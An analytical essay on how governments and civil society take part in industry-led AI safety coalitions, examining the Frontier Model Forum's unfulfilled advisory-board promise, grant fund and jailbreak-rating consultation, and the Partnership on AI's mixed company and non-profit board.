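# Governments and civil society in industry-led AI safety coalitions

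## What an industry-led safety coalition is, and the ways outsiders take part

An industry-led safety coalition is a body that AI companies found, fund or control, and that sets or promotes shared safety practices. Through it, competing companies can agree on matters such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The standard example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023 that deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Member firms fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board, according to its *Our mission* page.

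Almost every such body promises to involve governments and civil society. Civil society here means organisations outside government and business, excluding universities: rights groups, consumer groups, unions, charities and non-profit research bodies. Defenders of these promises usually claim that outsiders make a coalition's work more effective and more legitimate. But "involve" can mean anything from putting outsiders on a mailing list to giving them a veto, and nobody can test either claim without knowing what it means in a given case.

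### Lobbies, standards bodies, consortia and laws

Legal form does little to distinguish an industry-led safety coalition from a trade lobby. The Forum and trade associations both fall under section 501(c)(6) of US tax law, which covers business leagues. The IRS, the US tax authority, describes these as associations that promote a common business interest, and trade associations may lobby when it serves their purpose. The Forum differs in that it has a safety mandate and says it does not lobby.

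A standards organisation differs in its procedure. A US statute of 2004, quoted in Competition Policy International (2019), defines one as a body that develops voluntary standards through openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. A coalition with only company representatives on its board would have trouble meeting the "balance of interests" requirement. The statute protects standards organisations from the strictest form of antitrust liability. AMTSO, an association that writes standards for testing anti-virus software, claimed this protection when the testing firm NSS sued it. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened, arguing that whether AMTSO qualified as a standards organisation was still an open question of fact.

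A government consortium may include the same companies as an industry-led coalition, but a public agency convenes it and sets its terms. A law binds companies that never agreed to it, and courts enforce it.

Several arrangements lie between a coalition and a law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to keep. A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for its own industry, with or without a public regulator overseeing it. Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them.

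Enforcement is the weak point of the AI bodies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, uses the Forum as one example of self-regulation without an independent certifier, which it rates the weakest of the four arrangements it compares. Three of the mechanisms it examines cannot work under that arrangement, because a company's attestation about itself means little until a trusted third party verifies it. The paper acknowledges that this result is partly a matter of definition, because a consortium that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors would not count as this kind of self-regulation and might score better.

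### Why rivals form one

One reason to form a coalition is to share expertise. Felstead (2025) lists ways competing developers could usefully work together in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They could test each other's models to catch problems a single company would miss, and report accidents and near-misses to one another so that others can avoid repeating them. They could also pool computing power for safety work, or agree in advance to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

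A stronger reason is the fear that cutting corners is profitable. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, treat safety as a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by defecting. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two developers each decide whether to spend three months testing a model. If both test, each earns 6. If both skip testing, each earns 3, because accidents drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and earns 8, while its rival earns 1. Each developer therefore earns more by skipping, whatever the other does (8 rather than 6, or 3 rather than 1), so both skip and earn 3 instead of 6.

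Now suppose that a coalition publishes the names of members that skip testing, and that the lost business cuts the payoff for skipping while the rival tests from 8 to 5. If *p* is the probability that the rival tests, testing earns 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and skipping earns 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so testing is now the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. This example includes two of the five factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation, a low advantage from defecting alone and high trust. The others are a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if everyone defects, and limited exposure for a company that cooperates alone. The need for trust is perhaps the most concrete reason to let outsiders in, because a company has little reason to believe a competitor's report on itself and rather more to believe an external evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the developer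 that tests its models or checks its safety practices.

The model assumes that being first brings a large advantage. The paper presenting it acknowledges this assumption and cites work suggesting that late entrants often do better. If being first brings no great advantage, there is much less pressure to race. The paper also argues that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces have together raised the cost of failure. On that account, a coalition is one of several things that support safety.

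Companies' wish to shape or forestall regulation is mostly inferred from their incentives. Askell and colleagues note that unsafe products can bring burdensome regulation on a whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the industry contracts or collapses and society needs a generation to rebuild trust in the technology. It compares AI with nuclear power, where American operators police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The nuclear industry created INPO in reaction to events, but the paper argues that AI companies could act earlier and that governments should encourage them to. It says the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. It also identifies a free-rider problem, since a company can benefit from the industry's good reputation without contributing to it. The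 aim of shaping public rules is stated more openly. At its founding, the Forum said it would feed into the AI work of the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries.

Antitrust law gives companies their own reason to want government officials involved. Rivals could gain by agreeing to end a price war, but consumers would lose, so competition authorities have good reason to distrust agreements to compete less. Felstead lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns about joint safety work, and a mutual promise to pause development could look like such a restriction. He argues that the possibility of a case may be enough to deter cooperation, and he quotes Anthropic asking regulators in 2024 to clarify what they permit.

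### A scale of involvement

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranked the ways American cities let poor residents take part in public programmes by how much power residents had over the outcome. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal scheme for run-down neighbourhoods. She counted the lowest two of her eight rungs (manipulation and therapy) as no participation at all, and called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) gave residents real power.

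Advisory bodies belong under placation, because the residents advise and the powerful keep the right to decide. They can also rank lower, like the citizens' committees Arnstein describes that served mostly as letterheads, and at whose meetings the officials advised the citizens. Her example of partnership is Philadelphia, where a residents' council held five of eleven seats on the policy committee. The other six members could win every vote if they voted together. But the residents' council also had over $20,000 a month for its own organisers and planners, and no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, they did so because of residents' angry demands.

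Arnstein called her ladder a simplification. She wrote that real life might have 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The ladder fits an AI coalition even less well, because one of the outsiders is the state, which can pass laws. Outsiders are also unlikely to gain full control of an industry body, so the version below replaces citizen control with supervision from above.

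| Step | What outsiders get | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Reports and briefings | Who sees the evidence, and who sees only the conclusions? |
| Being consulted | A request for their views; the coalition keeps the decision | Who must answer objections, and in writing? |
| Advising | A seat on a standing group that may recommend but cannot decide (an advisory body) | Who sets the agenda and picks the advisers? |
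| Working jointly | A part in drafting rules or running tests | Who holds the pen when the two sides disagree? |
| Sharing decisions | Votes or a veto over rules, budget or appointments | Who votes, and can the companies win without any outsider? |
| Supervising | Power to approve, inspect or order changes | Who can overrule the companies when they are unanimous? |

The questions matter more than the names of the steps, since a "governing council" may have no vote and a "working group" may write the whole rule. A coalition can be at different steps for different decisions or different outsiders.

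### The roles of governments and civil society

Governments have more ways to take part than anyone else, and they often hold several roles at once:

- Convener: officials call the companies together and set the topic.
- Member: an agency joins with the same rights as other members.
- Adviser: officials comment on drafts without a vote.
- Recipient of information: companies report risks or incidents to an agency, which may or may not be able to act on them.
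- Customer: the state buys only from firms that meet a standard. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using companies' safety commitments and verification records in public procurement.
- Supervisor: a public authority approves or polices the private rules.
- Threat of regulation: the government stays outside, and companies behave better because it might legislate.

In standards work, a government can be both member and customer. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) sets US policy on how federal agencies take part in developing voluntary consensus standards and how they use them. According to TIA, a telecommunications trade association, agencies must use these standards instead of their own unless doing so is unlawful or impractical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a supervisory role,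 in which government would license private bodies that have shown independence from industry. Developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models.

Civil society groups have fewer roles than governments and, unless they hold a board seat, less formal power. A group can join the coalition as a member, have one of its people serve as a director, or advise. It can also act as an evaluator, if it has the technical staff and the companies give it access. Or it can stay outside and criticise, which means losing inside knowledge but keeping its independence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* gives the public and civil society the role of "feedback and oversight", which means reporting risks and harms and joining in public scrutiny. Most of this is close to consultation on the scale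 above.

A seat in a coalition gives its holder less influence than it appears to if no organised group backs them. Arnstein thought that partnership worked best when residents' leaders answered to an organised community and had money to hire, and fire, their own experts. The same conditions plausibly apply to a small charity facing a company's research department. A group that depends on the companies for funding or access also risks capture, in which a rule-making or oversight body is steered by the interests it should constrain.

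### Effectiveness and three sources of legitimacy

A coalition is effective if it changes what its members do and reduces harm, compared with what would have happened without it. This comparison is hard to make because a company may agree to a rule it was already following.

Legitimacy can mean that a body is justified in making rules for others or that people perceive it to be, and the two are easily confused. Fritz Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, starts from perceived legitimacy. People who believe a government is legitimate feel bound to obey even when a policy goes against their interests and they could easily get away with disobeying. He therefore argues that the need for legitimacy grows with what is at stake. A coalition that decides how much risk of a catastrophe the public should bear needs far more legitimacy than one that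 agrees on a format for test reports.

Scharpf names two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, government "by the people", comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, government "for the people", comes from policies that solve their common problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2010) added "throughput", the process between input and output. It covers whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether others can see how they did it, and whether organised groups have access and influence.

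Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report that scholars often assume a surplus of input legitimacy (participation) can make up for a lack of output legitimacy (results), and vice versa. They cite earlier work by Scharpf, though his 2003 paper holds that strength in one cannot fully replace the other. Schmidt and Wood are firm that good procedure cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, although bad procedure can discredit both results and participation.

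Civil society's contribution can fall under more than one of the three labels. Schmidt counts it as process when groups take part directly in decisions, and as input when they carry their constituents' concerns to the institution. It may also be output if their recommendations become policy. A technical charity on a drafting group may therefore improve a coalition's process without adding to its input legitimacy, because it represents only itself. Both theorists were writing about the European Union, whose powers trace back to elected governments. A coalition of companies has no electorate, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI developers' voluntary commitments as "failing" on legitimacy because they lack democratic authorisation.

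### One rule at three steps

In a hypothetical coalition of five developers, a draft rule requires each member's own staff to test every model for ten working days before release, to see whether it can help someone break into computer networks. A digital-rights group objects that ten days is too short and that staff should not evaluate their own employer's models.

Suppose first that the coalition only consults. It posts the draft for a month, receives forty comments and adopts the rule with a new sentence about "appropriate expertise". The group was able to comment but cannot find out why its objection failed. If the coalition had to publish a reply to each objection, process legitimacy would rise a little even if the rule stayed the same.

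Suppose instead that the coalition shares decisions. Its board has nine seats, five for the companies and four for outsiders, and a rule needs six votes. To pass a rule, the companies now need the vote of at least one outsider, and the outsiders need the votes of at least two companies. They settle on fifteen days, with an external evaluator repeating a sample of the tests. Input and process both improve, provided that the four outsiders are accountable to somebody. Deadlock also becomes more likely, and a safety rule protects nobody until it is passed. Scharpf notes that a government becomes less able to act as more players hold a veto. Membership is also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the result can leave.

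Under supervision, it cannot escape that way. A public agency must approve the rule, and every developer above a certain size must follow it, member or not. The agency sends the draft back and demands thirty days and outside testers. If its officials understand the tests, the rule probably does more good than either of the others. If they don't, they may approve a long and useless procedure that all these developers must follow. The rights group may again only be able to submit comments, this time to the agency.

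## The Frontier Model Forum: what it promised in 2023 and what it does in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and wrote outsiders into the plan from the first day. The launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, contains three promises:

- to ask governments and civil society, "in the coming weeks", how the companies should design the Forum and how outsiders could work with it;
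- to set up an Advisory Board within months, with members of varied backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities;
- to support public processes that already existed, namely the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the OECD's work on AI risks and standards, and the Trade and Technology Council, a channel between the United States and the European Union.

None of these promises would have given outsiders a vote. The founding companies planned to settle the charter, funding and governance themselves, through a working group and an executive board. On the six-step scale, the promises go no further than consultation and advice.

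One version of the consultation promise was weaker. In Google's text, the companies planned to consult on "the design of the Forum", but in *Our purpose*, an early page on the Frontier Model Forum's site, they planned to consult on "the work of the Forum". A group consulted on the design can argue about who should sit on the board, but if it is consulted only on the work, the board already exists and has chosen the topics.

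The public record does not show whether the consultation took place. The news section of the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page goes back to launch day and includes no report of a consultation. The companies may well have met privately with governments and charities that summer. If so, the public record does not show who took part or what changed as a result.

### The advisory board

In October 2023 the Forum appointed its first director, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, but it had not yet created its advisory board. Reuters (2023) reported that the Forum would do so "in the coming months", the same timetable as in July.

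In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum still wrote about the board in the future tense. Its mission page said that a "global advisory board" of leaders from across the AI field, including academia and civil society, would inform its work. This promise was firmer than the one in the launch announcement, which mentioned only diverse backgrounds and did not reserve a place for civil society.

By September 2026 that sentence was gone. The Frontier Model Forum now describes an executive director and an operating board of member firms' representatives, but no advisory board. Its news section announces the director, two new member companies, two rounds of grants and an information-sharing agreement, but does not mention any advisers or meetings of advisers. These public pages are weak evidence of what happened in private. The Forum could have gathered advisers informally, postponed the board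 or decided against it.

How much civil society lost is also uncertain. An advisory board can exist in name but have little influence, as Arnstein found with the citizens' committees of the 1960s. But publicly named advisers can at least ask openly why nobody followed their advice, or resign. Without such a board, civil society has no permanent place in the Forum's published structure and takes part by invitation.

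### Members and the rule against lobbying

The membership rules keep outsiders off the operating board too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, to join, a firm must prove it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum also looks for a proven commitment to safety and security and a willingness to contribute to its mission.

The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. It says it deliberately made this definition wider than "current state of the art" so that more parties could contribute. The wider definition helps companies slightly behind the leaders, but not charities or government testing agencies, which have no model to qualify with. Since members' representatives make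 up the board, these organizations cannot get a vote.

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and membership has stayed at six. xAI, the maker of Grok, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek. The membership list does not show whether absent firms never applied or the Forum turned them down. Either way, any practice the six agree on does not cover some of their competitors.

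The Forum's policy against lobbying still lets it give the government a good deal of advice. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) promised to inform the debate and not to advocate specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers build on existing information channels rather than create new ones, and asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Neither request amounts to backing a bill, so the Forum can fairly call this informing Congress, but both would suit the firms that pay its fees.

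### Papers, and comments to US agencies

Outsiders mostly get publications from the Forum. By September 2026 it had released eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from basic security to the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. Anyone can read them, so the general public is informed, which is the lowest step of the scale.

The Frontier Model Forum based a brief on biological safety tests partly on input from external experts in AI and biology. That is closer to joint work than to consultation, although the Forum published the brief as its own. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page describes a programme that combines insights from academia, industry and government, but does not mention civil society.

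In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed three tiers for sharing information from biological safety tests, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Some information would be public, some would go only to networks of trusted experts, and some would stay private. Tiers make sense because detailed results could help somebody make a weapon. But the line between the second tier and the third determines whether an outside expert can check a company's claim that its model is safe. The companies under examination drew that line, since the proposal reflects what the report calls preliminary thinking across the member firms.

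The roles are reversed with US agencies, which hold consultations that the Forum responds to. The Forum has filed five comments, on topics including the misuse of models, biological risks and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It also joined the US safety institute's consortium in February 2024. All its comments on record went to US agencies. Its list of publications contains no submission to the G7, the OECD or the US-EU council that the founders named in 2023, though staff may have helped those bodies in ways that left no document.

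### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the only channel through which outsiders appear to have made real decisions for a time. It started in October 2023 with more than $10 million for AI safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the donors as the four founding companies, three philanthropic bodies (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and one individual, Jaan Tallinn.

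At first an outside non-profit, rather than the companies, ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator. That suggests Meridian made the final decisions on grants, but the description does not state this.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the AI Safety Fund directly since then. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published that December, lists eleven recipients of more than $5 million in total. The Forum said the remaining money would go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent obstacles to progress.

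A body with only company representatives on its board now manages money meant for independent research into those companies' products, though there is no sign that the companies pushed Meridian out. Researchers who want a second grant must seek it from the firms' own association. The awards may be fair, and the philanthropic donors may have a say in them that the Forum does not describe, but outsiders cannot tell whether a project likely to embarrass a member would have the same chance as any other.

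The Forum also reworded its mission over the same period. In September 2024 its second aim was to advance "independent research and science" on frontier AI safety. By September 2026 that aim was to advance the science of safety and security, without the word "independent". The change is consistent with what happened to the fund, though it may only be an edit.

### The information-sharing agreement

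Information sharing may be the Forum's most useful work, but governments and civil society benefit from it least of all the Forum's work. The Forum's founders gave it a mandate to set up secure ways for companies, governments and other interested parties to share information about AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page expressly includes civil society in that mandate.

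In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, it covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (reproducible ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and tampered training data;
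- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission, and the people who may be behind them;
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Only member firms receive information shared under the agreement. Before the agreement existed, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

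The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and better safety protocols. The Forum used the exchange to write guidance on requests that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, and to build test data for them. It says the shared information has supported the firms' efforts to make their models safer. This is plausible, since a company can't easily block an attack it doesn't know about, but the update gives no figures or detailed examples that would let outsiders check the claim.

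The Forum plans to bring in more participants, starting with other frontier AI companies. It intends to set up further channels for governments and other outsiders "as needed", but gives no date.

US officials do get some information from member firms outside the Forum. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Through these channels, an agency hears from one company at a time. The Forum describes no way for agencies to see the six members' pooled information about one another's flaws. It also describes no route for civil society comparable to the companies' channels to government.

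There is an argument for keeping regulators out of such an exchange. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that mixing them up can produce mechanisms too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. That seems right, because engineers who share details of a flaw in order to fix it may write less freely if the same message goes to an authority that can punish their employer. But this means the agreement does not provide oversight, and a government that wants oversight has to get it some other way.

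Meserole also testified that policymakers had known too little about where AI's cyber abilities were heading, and that the newest models should have surprised nobody because they followed a trend nearly two years old. He concluded that existing channels needed strengthening. One could equally conclude that the Forum, which has a mandate to inform governments, had not got through to them, although a small non-profit can hardly be the only reason they missed the trend.

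### The comment period on jailbreak ratings

In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum asked the public to comment on its framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0, which rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how wide a range of attacks they allow, and how easy they are to use and to discover. The first factor carries the most weight.

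The companies produced this version. Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked the Forum's staff and "the security experts across member companies who put this together", and Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed. The only statements in the announcement are from five of the six members, all but Meta.

Outside experts and organisations can email comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum will then review them "in consultation with our members" and add what it considers relevant to a new version. It has not committed to publishing the comments or explaining why it rejected any.

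The comments also come late, after the members have settled on the four factors, but they can still improve the details. The Forum wants to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and outside security researchers are well placed to find cases where the ratings diverge.

The framework probably grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the government placed export controls on both, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

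Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It also said the events had shown the need for a consistent way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic had started drafting a shared framework for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would develop the framework with the administration as well as other companies. In July Anthropic published an early draft, which it said it was developing with feedback from industry partners and the government, and also invited criticism from academia and civil society.

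Anthropic says the suspension prompted its draft, but it is less certain that the draft became the Forum's framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called the two documents "strikingly similar" but had no confirmation that Anthropic had carried its work over. Both documents use the same four factors under slightly different names, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed both efforts, so a common origin is likely. The Forum's announcement mentions neither the suspension nor the earlier draft. The members might have written something similar without the dispute, since models were getting better at hacking and the firms were already exchanging jailbreaks.

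If the dispute was the cause, the government influenced the Forum far more as an outside threat than through any seat or consultation. Within three weeks, several member firms were working on a common standard. Civil society groups have no comparable means of pressure. Anthropic invited their views, among others, in July, and they can now write to the Forum's comment address.

The dispute also shows why the choice of factors matters to people outside the companies. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass gave users almost nothing that weaker models could not. A scale that gives most weight to added ability would therefore have rated it low, and Anthropic could have shown that rating to the government in June. That rating might have been correct. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But any developer whose model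 might face suspension has an interest in a scale that measures danger against what is already available. A hospital or a water company might want more weight on how badly an attack could hurt the people who depend on it. It can send the Forum that objection before 21 December, but the members can reject it without giving a reason.

### For and against a company-only board

The Forum's case for its structure has to be put together from several of its documents. Its members build and run the models, so they have the technical and operational knowledge needed to design workable tests and safeguards. Some of the material is also dangerous. Experts review everything from the Forum's cyber workstream before publication, because a paper about a threat can help the people who pose it.

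The sharing agreement had to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law before the firms would use it. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public, since a firm that expects its flaws to be publicized has a reason not to disclose them. He also argued that building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up new institutions.

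Critics want information shared more widely. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published in August 2026, outside researchers complain that third parties often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. They argue that companies should disclose the existence of jailbreaks to policymakers, and to users and the wider public when it is safe. They are criticizing developers' reporting systems rather than the Forum's board, but their argument implies that the Forum's agreement among six firms leaves out most of the people who need to know. The objection in *Beyond Training* also applies to the Forum, since no independent certifier checks what the members report about themselves.

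The Forum has conceded an important part of the critics' case. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". A month earlier, the Forum had published a brief on a core threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, and had described the threshold as an emerging industry consensus. Setting such a threshold partly involves measurement, for which the companies have the expertise. But it also involves deciding how much danger the public should live with, and the report says that decision requires input from others.

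Secrecy is a good reason to limit who reads the details of a jailbreak, but not who votes on a budget or helps set priorities, because neither task requires those details. It is an even weaker reason to exclude governments, which routinely handle secret material and whose testers have already examined a member's safeguards. Antitrust concerns are, if anything, a reason to include officials.

Delay is a more serious objection. Six firms with broadly similar interests needed about a year to agree on what to tell one another. If agencies and rights groups had taken part, the firms might have needed much longer or shared less. That could justify excluding outsiders from the sharing agreement, but it does not explain the missing advisory board, which would have had no vote and could not have delayed anything.

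## The Partnership on AI: civil society groups as members and directors

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that publishes recommended practices for building and using AI. Outsiders hold about half the seats on its board, but none on the Frontier Model Forum's. Researchers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and its laboratory DeepMind led PAI's creation in late 2016. According to PAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it became a multi-stakeholder body in 2017, when six directors from non-profits joined the board.

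The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners, which is every member of the Forum except Anthropic. The Partnership therefore gives some idea of what happens when largely the same companies share a board with outsiders.

### The board and the budget

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. About five years after the Partnership's founding, the board amended the bylaws to open the company seats to firms other than the founders, and it planned to grow to 18 directors, according to *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The other half of the seats belongs to "public benefit entities", which include universities and public bodies as well as non-profits.

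The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* page, in a version that predates changes in August 2025, names 18 directors, nine of them from companies. Of the other nine, three come from universities, one from the BBC and five from civil society: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Ford Foundation, the Brookings Institution, the AI Collaborative and a disarmament centre in Vienna. None of the five comes from a union or a consumer group.

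Three new directors joined the Partnership on AI in August 2025 as other directors' terms ended, and the Partnership listed workers' rights among their areas of expertise. In early 2026, Jatin Aythora of the BBC replaced Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair. The two new vice-chairs are Nicol Turner Lee, who founded a research group called the AI Equity Lab, and an employee of the bank Capital One.

If decisions need a simple majority, neither half of an 18-member board can outvote the other, but a nineteenth director may be able to break ties. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, appears to report 19 voting directors and 18 volunteers, so the nineteenth director is probably the paid chief executive.

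The Partnership's more than 100 partner organisations apparently do not elect its board. The Partnership had to explain on its US tax form if members could choose directors, and it gave no explanation. The other rights groups therefore did not elect the director from the ACLU, and they probably cannot vote her out.

The Partnership on AI took in about $9 million in 2024. In 2025 companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropies 47%. Each company partner makes an annual contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot direct that money to a particular report or withdraw it from one it dislikes. A company can still leave and stop contributing altogether, as the staff presumably know.

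Governments can join too. The 2025 partner list includes the Korea AI Safety Institute, a state research body, as well as UNICEF and two other UN agencies. They appear alongside companies and charities, with no separate category for observers. The list includes no other national AI testing body, such as CAISI in the United States, and the 18-person roster includes no government official. The bylaws reserve no seats for governments as such, although a public agency might qualify for one in the non-company half.

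Board seats also give limited power over the Partnership's publications. Directors approve the overall research plan and admit new partners, but they do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects. This rule is meant to stop companies from suppressing findings that could hurt their profits, but it also prevents the ACLU's director from using her vote to strengthen a weak recommendation. The Partnership's tax return reports that directors work about one hour a week, unpaid, which would hardly be enough time to supervise drafting.

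| Decision | Who makes it | Civil society's part |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan and strategy | The board | Some of the votes in the non-company half |
| Admission of partners | The board | The same votes |
| Choice of directors | Apparently the board itself | Only the directors already there |
| Text of guidance | Staff, drawing on committees and working groups | Joint work on drafts, and public comments |
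| Whether to follow the guidance | Each company | None |

### Access Now's resignation

The digital-rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI with some reservations. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles a first step and asked for binding safeguards to back them. It left in October 2020, about a year after joining, because it did not think its membership was changing how companies behaved.

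In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted human rights impact assessments and an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It wrote that the members disagreed too much for their joint publications to be useful to a group with such firm positions.

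VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported that more than half of the Partnership on AI's 100-plus members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. But this majority gives civil society little influence if partners cannot vote on the final text and companies do not have to act on it.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, answered that its programmes were only two years old and that changing industry practice takes time. She said corporate members had already made some incremental changes, citing among other examples Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also cited the Partnership's work on fairness but declined to name the companies involved, so outsiders could not check that part of her answer. Joining a research challenge is weak evidence that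 a company has changed how it treats the people its products affect.

On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. It had published educational material on the technology without taking a position on its use. It had, however, opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Amazon and Microsoft, two of its founders, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, which probably made agreement on a ban much harder.

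Both companies suspended sales of the technology to police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States. At the time, the ACLU and other partners were campaigning for legal bans in cities, state legislatures and Congress. VentureBeat does not establish what persuaded the companies, but the timing suggests public pressure mattered more than conversations inside the Partnership.

The two complaints needed different remedies. A rule requiring companies to answer civil society's objections in writing would have been a small burden and would have partly addressed the complaint about consultation, but it would not have produced a ban. Even with a veto over the Partnership's publications, Access Now could only have blocked texts it disliked, and Amazon could have kept selling the product. The group needed a law to get a ban that companies could not ignore. It was therefore reasonable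 for Access Now to use its limited staff time elsewhere and for groups with less absolute aims to stay.

VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but none of them is on the 2025 partner list. The list does not explain why, and they may have left for the same reason as Access Now or let their membership lapse because they had other priorities. The 2025 list still includes the ACLU, Article 19 and Data & Society, which all work on rights or the social effects of technology.

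### How the Partnership wrote its guidance on AI models

The Partnership's guidance for safe foundation model deployment shows what civil society can gain by staying. A foundation model is a general model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that others can build products on. The guidance covers what developers should do before, during and after releasing one.

Work began in December 2022, when the Partnership on AI formed a steering committee on AI safety. Its *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* lists committee members from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and research institutes. In April 2023 the Partnership opened a wider round of meetings and workshops to draft what it then called "shared protocols". The Partnership on AI (2023) named eleven of the institutions whose staff it consulted. Seven were AI companies or their laboratories,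 including OpenAI and Microsoft, and four were research or policy bodies, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and The Future Society.

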